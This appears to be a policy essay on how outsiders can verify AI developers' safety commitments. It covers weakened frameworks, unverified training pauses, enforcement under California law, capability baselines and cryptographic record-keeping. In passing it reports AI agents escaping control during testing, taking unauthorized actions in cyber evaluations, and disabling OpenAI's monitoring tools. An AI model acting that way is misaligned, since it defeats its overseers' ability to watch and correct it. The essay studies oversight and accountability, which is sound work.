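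The statistical case for the duty is modest. On the strict reading, 70% of material changes were silent in prose announcements and 61% in itemised changelogs, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items a company publishes, which correlates with lower silence (−0.58) more strongly than the length of the account does (−0.24). Zhu contrasts Microsoft, which published six items for 21 changes and had a silent rate of 86%, with OpenAI, which published twelve items for 42 changes and had a rate of 57%. But both companies published two items for every seven changes, so the number of items relative to the size of the revision can't explain why OpenAI did better. Across all eight revisions, that ratio has almost no correlation with silence (−0.13). The specificity of the items probably matters more than their number.

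A redline takes less work to produce than a prose summary, and it is harder to leave changes out of one. Zhu tested a redline of Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found 61 commitments and five material changes, all five visible in the redline. On a strict reading, Anthropic's prose accounts of the revision didn't mention two of the five. One of those two affected which internal models a Risk Report must cover. Version 3.0 compared an internal model's risks with those of the company's public models, whereas version 3.4 compares them with those of models in earlier reports. Under the later wording, Anthropic can leave out an internal model that is riskier than anything it has released, as long as the model isn't significantly riskier than one it has already reported on and the company isn't using it for large-scale autonomous research.

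Zhu suggests that a redline would automatically satisfy the proposed duty. That seems wrong on the proposal's own terms, because a redline doesn't show the direction of a change, and no document from Anthropic gave the direction of two of the five changes in version 3.1. Redlines also work badly for complete rewrites. If Anthropic had published one for version 3.0, it would probably have shown most of the old policy struck out and most of the new one inserted, with little to connect a deleted promise to its replacement, so readers need a list of changes for a revision of that size.

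Developers would still decide what to put on the list and how to label it. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, while Zhu coded four of the five material changes as weakenings. A legal duty won't settle such disagreements, but it would replace a vague account with specific statements that critics could compare with the two texts. A regulator could also penalise a false or missing entry more easily than an unhelpful explanation. The work is small for a company that can afford to train these models. A sensible rule would require the list, a redline, permanent copies of every earlier version, and the exact dates on which each version applied.

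A rule requiring developers to list changes to their commitments would make weakenings visible but would not prevent them. It would have made little difference when Anthropic ended its unconditional pause commitment, because the company announced the change and defended it at length. The October 2024 change is a better argument for the rule. It replaced a promise to pause with a promise to act promptly, and listing it might have started the public debate sixteen months earlier.

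UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. The company has since determined that it has met its automated-research threshold, so a revision could change the consequences of that determination. A verifier will need a saved copy of version 3.4 to judge what Anthropic does before any revision.

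## What developers' conduct so far shows

Outsiders deciding whether to believe a developer's next promise often have little evidence except how it treated earlier ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the developer gave up to comply and whether anyone would have noticed a breach.

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be one of two kinds. A reliable developer always keeps its word. An opportunist keeps it 90% of the time when compliance is cheap and 20% of the time when it is costly. The developer then keeps three cheap promises. An opportunist would have done the same with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the observer's confidence that the developer is reliable rises from 50% to only

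$$\frac{1}{1+0.729} = 58\%.$$

Keeping one costly promise raises it to $1/(1+0.2) = 83\%$. It would take about fifteen cheap promises to do as much.

These figures assume that the observer sees every breach. If an opportunist complies with probability $q$ and outsiders detect a breach with probability $d$, the opportunist gets through a test with no detected breach with probability $1 - d(1-q)$. For a burdensome promise ($q = 0.2$), that probability is 0.76 if outsiders detect only 30% of breaches, and the observer's confidence rises to just 57%.

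| No breach seen after | Outsiders detect every breach | Outsiders detect 30% of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Three cheap promises | 58% | 52% |
| One costly promise | 83% | 57% |
| Three costly promises | 99% | 69% |

A breach is harder to interpret than the example suggests, because even a reliable developer makes mistakes. If a reliable developer breaks 5% of its promises, one broken promise lowers an observer's confidence that the developer is reliable from 50% to 33% when compliance was easy, and to 6% when it was difficult. An opportunist may also keep its promises for years so that rivals will believe it in the generation that decides the race. Its past rate of compliance would then be a poor guide to whether it will comply in that generation.

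### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company promised in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

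In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by releasing models without these assessments. The releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The evidence is in OpenAI's public system cards for the three releases, none of which mentions the tiers. OpenAI did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. The Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

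OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. The reply doesn't explain the missing tiers. They may exist in an internal file, which could be an innocent explanation if the framework requires OpenAI only to assign tiers and not to publish them. An investigator would need to see that file and its date, because a tier that OpenAI assigned after the allegation would not show that it had complied at release.

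If the tiers don't exist, what we can infer from the breach depends on why the company didn't set them. Filling in four numbers takes little effort, and leaving them out for three releases in a row looks more like one persistent oversight than three separate decisions. But a high tier for loss of control might have required safeguards that delayed a release. In that case, complying would have been burdensome, and the omission is much worse evidence about the company.

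The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI in February of breaking the same law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cyber risk. The watchdog argued that this rating required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed it couldn't (Fortune, 2026). Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that OpenAI said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. The release and the rating were public, so the dispute was entirely about what OpenAI had promised.

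Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that in August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Following the rule would have meant holding back a product, so the exception is fairly strong evidence about how xAI treated the rule.

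The other case involves Google, which had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, then that it had also run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Outsiders could see the jump in performance, but only Google knew which model it had evaluated and when.

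### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 looks more like the costly test in the example, although the promise behind it was loose. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that OpenAI had always said it would take action "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. Nobody could have shown that OpenAI broke that promise, because it depends on what the company feels and any action would satisfy it.

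OpenAI said it was pausing some model work and slowing Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical threshold for cyber risk. The training pause covered some of its reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks. All the evidence for this came from OpenAI. Only its staff could see whether the training stopped, and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered a week in July, before the pause began. Astra's release in early September doesn't show whether OpenAI slowed it, since nobody outside the company knows the original planned date.

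An unverified pause deserves less credit than a verified one. Suppose an opportunistic developer would really pause 20% of the time, and another 40% of the time would announce a pause but not fully carry it out. An observer who can't tell these apart should be about 63% confident after an announcement that the developer isn't an opportunist, compared with 83% after a verified pause.

The pause also had benefits for OpenAI. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) describes two companies preparing to sell shares to the public and apparently competing to look more attentive to safety. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that without a pause it would have lost more researchers. I think he is probably right on both points. But a pause that reassures investors and keeps staff from leaving is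 less of a sacrifice than it looks, and outsiders can't learn much from it about what OpenAI would do when nobody was watching.

Anthropic's pauses became public about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company had halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after incidents it disclosed in July, and had briefly stopped its own. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the time of the announcement, most of that training had resumed, but some environments remained paused until staff reviewed them or updated the monitoring tools. Anthropic said it had needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where it tests models.

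No published promise seems to have required these pauses. Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional commitment to pause in February, and in mid-August it argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. The pauses are therefore evidence that it will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but not that it keeps promises when they become hard to keep. Outsiders still have little evidence of the training pause beyond Anthropic's word, although its outside evaluators presumably knew that their own work had stopped.

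The delay in disclosure also shows how easily rivals can misjudge each other. In mid-August, a competitor comparing the two companies' statements would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic wasn't, although Anthropic had probably already paused some of its training. A competitor following a trigger strategy could have started racing against a company that was holding back. The delay makes it less likely that Anthropic paused for the publicity, but a company that chooses when to reveal its pauses can also choose which ones to reveal.

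Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer version of Astra at the end of September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and authorisation. The cancellation is better evidence than the August pause in one respect, because customers can confirm that the product never arrived, but they can't confirm that OpenAI set this standard before it saw the results or that the model was good enough to be worth selling.

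Both companies said they would work with METR on reviews of their incidents. OpenAI also introduced a rule that could eventually produce a more useful record. Its new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the work automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Each alert tests whether the company follows its rule, so an evaluator with access to the alerts could count the failures. The count would be reliable only if the monitoring stayed on, and OpenAI later found that agents inside the company had been able to disable it.

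Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. Toner's version is better for safety if the company judges honestly, but Adler's is much easier for outsiders to check. They can count days, but they can't easily tell how much time is enough.

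### What California can do about a breach

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, so the Midas Project can publish an allegation but can't take it to court. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million. The law also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that broke a waiting period and then announced that it had complied could therefore face two penalties.

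If a court treated each missing tier as a separate violation, OpenAI would face at most $12 million in fines for missing four tiers in each of three releases. Gallagher puts the company's value at $730 billion. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing power to review its agents' past activity, so the maximum fine for one violation would pay for about two days of that work.

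California doesn't appear to have brought any case under SB 53 so far. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but under two older laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. California courts let the state base an unfair competition claim on violations of other laws, so SB 53 could still play a part.

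The older laws give the state some advantages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says Bonta wants remedies including court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money it obtained improperly and the surrender of related profits. The penalty under these laws is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so matching one maximum fine under SB 53 would take 400 violations. A court order would probably matter more than either fine, because OpenAI couldn't rewrite it the way it can rewrite its own framework.

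As part of California's suit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had failed to follow its own internal policies and had missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since. No court has ruled on the allegations.

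During the investigation, OpenAI told the state about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but according to the complaint it had publicly disclosed only 27. Outsiders relying on its publications would have known of about a third, which is close to the 30% detection rate in the example. Losing control of an agent isn't the same as breaking a promise, and some of the incidents may have been minor. But the share of all incidents that outsiders knew about is probably even lower, because OpenAI can report only those it has found.

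The state's powers to obtain evidence matter at least as much as the fines. In August, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September. In the complaint, filed less than seven weeks later, he says OpenAI had answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. A lawsuit gives the state stronger ways to demand documents and question staff under oath, but the process can take years, and OpenAI released three major models between June and September.

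OpenAI may be unable to answer every question quickly, even if it wants to. Infobae reports that the company was working through about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data to reconstruct its agents' activity month by month, which could take many months. A developer without orderly records of its tests can't easily prove that it kept its commitments.

SB 53 also requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack caused neither. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked California to amend the law to require monitoring for serious incidents of this kind during model training and evaluation. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California went further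 in November and proposed independent monitors at the labs and emergency shutdowns. Monitors would make the biggest difference to history-dependent commitments because they could see a breach before anyone had to sue over it.

### What a compliance score measures

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point wherever a company's own public documents showed it had kept its promise. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

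A zero could mean that a company hadn't kept its promise, or that it had kept it without publishing evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. If one company kept 90% of its promises and documented 60% of those, while another kept 60% and documented 90% of those, both would score 54%, even though the first kept many more of its promises.

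The problem is clearest in the scores for protecting model weights, which averaged 17%, with eleven companies at zero. Companies have good reason to guard their weights but not to describe how they do it, so these scores probably reflect secrecy more than neglect. Some of the eleven also develop few large models of their own.

Scores can be too high as well. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, because they had nothing to label. For the vaguest commitments, the researchers gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

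The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The gap may reflect better conduct, but the members include some of the largest companies, which have more people to write and publish safety documents. The scores also depended on the scorers' judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the answers, and about half would have matched by chance if both had awarded points at random at the average rate.

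The bigger limitation for history-dependent commitments is that the scores don't measure conduct over time. Where a question concerned a particular model, Wang and colleagues looked at each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. A company that had skipped outside testing for two earlier models and then done it for the flagship would have earned the point. The study is useful evidence about which companies documented their practices in 2024. It sensibly recommends that companies report what they did for each commitment, but those reports would need dates before anyone could use them to check a delay or a pause.

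### What staff can reveal

Many history-dependent commitments concern facts that employees know but companies don't publish. Employees know when a model became available inside the company, whether a training run really stopped, and sometimes who overruled a worried colleague.

A few employees willing to report a breach can make detection much more likely. In the earlier example, outsiders detected 30% of breaches. Suppose 20 employees also know about each breach, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 46%, which raises overall detection to 62%. After one costly promise with no visible breach, the observer's confidence then rises to 66%, rather than 57%. The real gain would be smaller because employees don't decide independently. They share the same managers, and many own shares in the same company. The gain would also vary with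 the promise, since hundreds of people may notice that staff have started using a model too early, but only a handful may know that someone changed a test result.

SB 53 protects some of these people. It bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the authorities about a violation of the law or a serious danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer on a product team who notices that colleagues are using a model too early may fall outside this protection, though California's general whistleblower law also covers employees who report violations to the government. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward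 after it sued OpenAI.

Most of what staff have publicly disclosed so far concerns pressure and risk rather than particular breaches. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher recounts. He didn't believe the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is valuable because he defended dropping the policy, and because it shows where a breach would be hardest to see. If a company persuades itself that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, the duty to pause never arises and its record shows no breach.

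In the complaint, Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the near future. Their warnings are informed opinion about where the technology is heading, but they don't establish that OpenAI broke a commitment. Departures are even weaker evidence. Axios named four senior people in safety or ethics roles who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. But people leave companies for many reasons, and a verifier can learn little from an unexplained resignation except whom to interview.

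An employee's disclosure is much more useful when it is specific, for example when it gives the date a team first used a model and includes a message confirming it. A regulator can compare that date with the company's published account and demand records from around that time. Silence from staff should be reassuring only if many employees would have known about a breach, recognized it as one, and had somewhere safe to report it.

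## Comparing a new model with its predecessors

Many safety rules take effect when a new model is clearly stronger than an older one. The developer may then have to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities, publish a new risk analysis or hold the model back. To check such a rule, a verifier has to know which older model is the baseline and whether the two models' scores are comparable, and even a complete set of dates doesn't establish either.

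### How a reassessment trigger works

Full testing for dangerous abilities is slow, so developers try to reserve it for models that may have changed enough to matter. Anthropic's October 2024 policy did this with a quick preliminary check that compared each model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic had to run another comprehensive assessment if the newer model had at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Otherwise it didn't have to test further, though its Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment anyway.

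Doubling both computing power and training efficiency would reach the fourfold margin. The margin also limited how far a model could advance between assessments. If a model was assessed as just below a danger threshold, the officer could cap further training at less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

An outsider could have checked the six-month limit much more easily than the fourfold limit on effective compute. Anthropic used calendar time only because it couldn't measure how much the improvements added, but anyone with the right dates can count six months. Effective compute depends on private performance data and on how the company weights different tests. Anthropic called the metric an open research question and said the company might replace it.

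Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in February 2026, and current frameworks let developers judge how much more capable a model must be to require a new analysis. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it meets two conditions: it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better than the last version Google fully assessed, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "materially".

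### Small updates that add up

Suppose a developer must reassess a model that is at least four times ahead of its baseline in effective compute, and releases a series of updates that each add 60%. If $E_n$ is the effective compute of version $n$ and $E_b$ that of the baseline, the trigger is

$$\frac{E_n}{E_b} \ge 4.$$

| Update | Ratio to the last fully assessed model | Ratio to the previous version |
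|---|---|---|
| First | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Second | 2.56 | 1.60 |
| Third | 4.10 | 1.60 |

If the baseline stays fixed until the next full assessment, the third update triggers a reassessment. If the baseline instead moves forward at every release, no update ever triggers one, and after ten updates a developer that had followed the rule every time would have a model about 110 times ahead of the last one it assessed in full.

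Small steps are also hard to measure. If two models each answer 200 independent questions and get around half right, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 5 percentage points. A real improvement of 4 points could easily go unnoticed, but five such improvements add up to 20 points, which would be obvious in a comparison of the last model with the first.

If the baseline never changed, then once one model was four times ahead of it, nearly every later model would be too, and the trigger would no longer separate large steps from small ones. Resetting the baseline only after a full assessment, as Anthropic did in 2024 and Google does now, is a sensible compromise.

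Anthropic's baseline could now change much more often than it did in April. Under version 3.1, Anthropic then compared new releases with the models in its most recent Risk Report, so the baseline could stay the same for three to six months. Version 3.4 also counts models whose risks the company has analysed in a system card or "other public artifact". If a brief analysis of each small update is enough, every release resets the baseline. Anthropic probably made this change in May, when it wrote in its changelog only that it had refined its approach to updates between reports. The consequences are limited because the next Risk Report must cover every public model, but several months can be a long time between full analyses.

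A promise can avoid this drift by naming a particular model to compare new ones with. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The word "clearly" still leaves the threshold vague.

### A threshold that lost its baseline

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to refer to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". DeepMind's 2025 revision changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu found that DeepMind announced at the same time that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

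The old wording wasn't strict, since the doubling was only an example, but an outsider could have estimated the rate for 2020 to 2024 and compared later years with it. Suppose an index of AI ability rose 10 points a year in that period, 16 points in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Progress in 2026 would be 2.4 times the old baseline. Under the new wording, a developer could instead compare 2026 with 2025, for a ratio of 1.5, or with the average for 2020 to 2025, for a ratio of about 2.2. A verifier who found a doubling therefore couldn't show that a developer who found none was wrong.

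The new wording also lets the baseline rise with progress. If AI progress is 50% faster each year than the year before, its pace never doubles from one year to the next, even though it is 2.25 times as fast after two years. A threshold meant to detect acceleration could therefore miss steady acceleration indefinitely.

Anthropic has struggled with the same definition. Version 3.0 of its policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 instead used the rate the company would expect without significant contributions from AI, which nobody can observe. Version 3.4 keeps that estimate and adds a second rate, the fastest Anthropic has seen sustained over at least three model generations without such contributions. This again gives a verifier something they could measure, but Anthropic still decides when AI's contributions became significant, and therefore which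 years count. Progress must be double both rates, so adding the second can only make the threshold harder to cross.

### Why scores stop being comparable

Even with a clear baseline, a test stops showing progress once models get nearly everything right. In a standard statistical model of test scores, an improvement that raises one model's score from 50% to 73% would raise a stronger model's score only from 98% to 99.3%, or about one more correct answer on a 100-question test.

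Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of its automated evaluations, so they were no longer useful for ruling out a higher level of autonomy (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026). By August, according to Axios, Anthropic had lost confidence in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in ability.

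Other measures show that whether Model 2 was "significantly more capable" depends on both the test and the baseline. thezvi reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index called AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

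A developer that replaces a saturated test can still compare new models with old ones if it runs both tests on at least one model that neither test is too easy or too hard for. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 80% on the old test, and B scores 30% and model C 55% on the new one. A verifier can use B's two scores to link the tests and tell that C is well ahead of A. Without B's score on the new test, C's 55% would look worse than A's 60%.

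A new model can score higher than its predecessor just because evaluators used better methods of drawing out its abilities. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 97%. That increase could easily exceed the difference between two generations of models.

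Retesting the older model with the new methods shows how much of an increase in score comes from the new model and how much from the methods. Suppose the older model originally scored 40% and the new model scores 60% with better methods. If the older model scores 55% when the developer retests it with those methods, the new model accounts for only 5 of the 20 points. The other 15 still matter for safety because they mean the older model was more capable than anyone had measured. The six-month limit in Anthropic's 2024 policy sensibly covered this case, since it could require a new assessment of a model that hadn't changed.

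Changes to the tasks also make models harder to compare. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for testing autonomy, because it thought the new ones were better. More recently, after Anthropic found that its pre-release tests had missed the misalignment behind its cybersecurity incidents, it added more tests, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These changes are improvements, but a later model that fails the exercise isn't necessarily worse than an earlier one that never took it.

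A developer's description of its own test is sometimes wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of a test called BenchCAD, but Anthropic hadn't yet made that change when it produced the published scores. Anyone who followed the description to test the next model would have used a different grader from the one behind those scores, and might have mistaken its effect for a change in ability. The mistake was minor and Anthropic corrected it openly, but a verifier with only the original card couldn't have found it.

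Running the old model again could address many of these problems, but outsiders often can't, because retirement ends ordinary access to a model even if its developer keeps the weights. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, examined 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and 17 of the models lasted less than two years.

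A model's recommended replacement can make substantially different decisions. Ku and Siddiqui compared decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B on 50 approve-or-decline cases. The hosting company Groq recommended GPT-OSS 120B as the successor to Llama 3.3 70B. The two models disagreed on 19 cases (38%), whereas running the same model three times changed its decision in only about 2% of cases. The settings also differed, including the limits on answer length, so the change of model may not account for all the disagreement.

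### From "very low" to "low"

Developers also summarise each generation with a risk rating, which can lose its meaning in the same way as a test score. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. That increase would have broken a promise that risk would never rise between generations, but a verifier who compared only the "very low" ratings would have missed it.

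The August 2026 Risk Report raised the rating for misalignment to "low". Anthropic later attributed this to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. thezvi reads the report's individual claims as implying that the risk was still very low, and thinks the company chose the higher rating out of caution.

Greater uncertainty can be a real increase in risk. Suppose a company was sure in February that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%. By August it still thinks this is probably right, but sees a 5% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 5%. The expected risk is now

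$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 5\% \approx 0.35\%,$$

more than three times as high, although the company's most likely estimate hasn't changed. According to thezvi, Anthropic defined risk in August as total expected harm after mitigation, so uncertainty of this kind belongs in the rating.

The February and August ratings may not have measured the same thing. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the threat "sabotage" and began its argument with prior expectations about the models. In August, the company called it "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and began with the claim that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also retroactively worsened its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its filters. A comparison that used the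 original rating would wrongly suggest that this risk had appeared since February.

Until the June corrections, the summary of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 system card gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Readers who relied on the summary could have seen a rise in risk from the previous model that Anthropic didn't intend to report.

The August change is good evidence that Anthropic had become more worried, but it doesn't show how much more. If "very low" meant anything under 1%, the risk could rise from 0.1% to 0.9% without changing the label, but a much smaller rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would change it. Anthropic could make its ratings comparable by attaching a range of probabilities to each label and rating the previous generation again whenever it changes its method.

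### What a developer would have to keep

Most of these comparisons remain possible if the developer keeps the right material.

| What to keep | What a verifier could then do |
|---|---|
| Model weights and the software that runs them | Put an old model through a new test |
| The exact test, with its tools and environment | Put a new model through an old test |
| Prompts, number of attempts and other settings | Separate a better model from a better method |
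| The grader, including any AI model that does the grading | Reproduce the published score |
| Every raw answer, task by task | Grade old answers by new rules |

Storing the weights is cheap, since a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. It costs more to protect the weights from theft and keep them usable as chips and software change. Raw answers are worth keeping even where the weights survive, because a verifier can regrade the answers without access to the model. All of this material is more useful if outsiders can confirm that nobody has altered it, and cryptographic methods can help them do so.

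The law doesn't yet meet this need. Ku and Siddiqui point out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep certain technical documents for ten years, but automatically generated logs for a minimum of only six months. Neither rule requires anyone to keep the model in working order. For a model with the median lifespan in their sample, the documents would outlast ordinary access by more than eight and a half years, while the earliest logs could be deleted before the model was retired.

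Anthropic has voluntarily gone further, promising in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. That should cover Opus 4.5, the baseline for its earlier promise, and probably Model 2. But the promise doesn't cover test settings or raw answers, or give a verifier the right to run the models.

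Keeping everything can also conflict with safety. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would have deleted a model's weights as a last resort if it couldn't protect them adequately. That may be the right decision for a dangerous model, but the developer should first run any tests it expects to need for later comparisons and keep the answers. In other cases, it would be sensible to keep a baseline model and its test records for as long as any current commitment refers to it, and then until a regulator can no longer bring a case.

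## Technical evidence of past training and use

A developer that keeps its old weights, test settings and raw answers can still edit them after a dispute begins. Cryptography can prevent this with very little effort, and without the developer publishing anything about its models. It is much harder to show that the records were originally accurate and that none are missing. Quartz reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had called for a joint way to slow frontier development, while warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

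### Fixing a record without publishing it

The basic tool is the hash, the short code that Zhu used to identify versions of safety frameworks. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Anyone who has a file can compute its hash, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find two different files with the same hash. So a developer can hash a training record today, give the hash to a regulator and keep the record. If the developer hands over the record two years later, the regulator can hash it and compare the two codes.

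Short records need extra protection because they can be easy to guess. A rival who obtains the hash of "training ended on 2 March" can hash the same sentence with every date in the year and find the match almost instantly. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it and keeping the number secret until it reveals the record.

A large developer would have millions of records, and a structure called a Merkle tree lets it fix them all with a single hash. Take a log with four entries:

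1. Training ended, 2 March.
2. Tests for dangerous abilities began, 4 March.
3. Tests ended, 15 March.
4. Staff began using the model, 17 March.

The developer hashes each entry to get $H_1$ to $H_4$, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes them again:

$$H_{12} = h(H_1 \| H_2), \qquad H_{34} = h(H_3 \| H_4), \qquad \text{root} = h(H_{12} \| H_{34}).$$

The developer sends the regulator only the root. To open the fourth entry later, the developer sends that entry with its random number, plus $H_3$ and $H_{12}$. The regulator computes $H_4$ from the entry and its random number, combines it with $H_3$ to get $H_{34}$, and combines that with $H_{12}$ to get the root. If the result matches the root received in March, the entry is the one the developer committed to then. The regulator learns nothing about what the other three entries contain. Opening one entry among a million requires sending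 only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

The log becomes append-only if each new root builds on the old one. When a fifth entry arrives, the new root can be $h(\text{root} \| H_5)$. The regulator already holds the old root, so it needs only $H_5$ to confirm that the first four entries are still there unchanged. A developer could keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to a rival, but the regulator and the rival would discover this if they compared roots.

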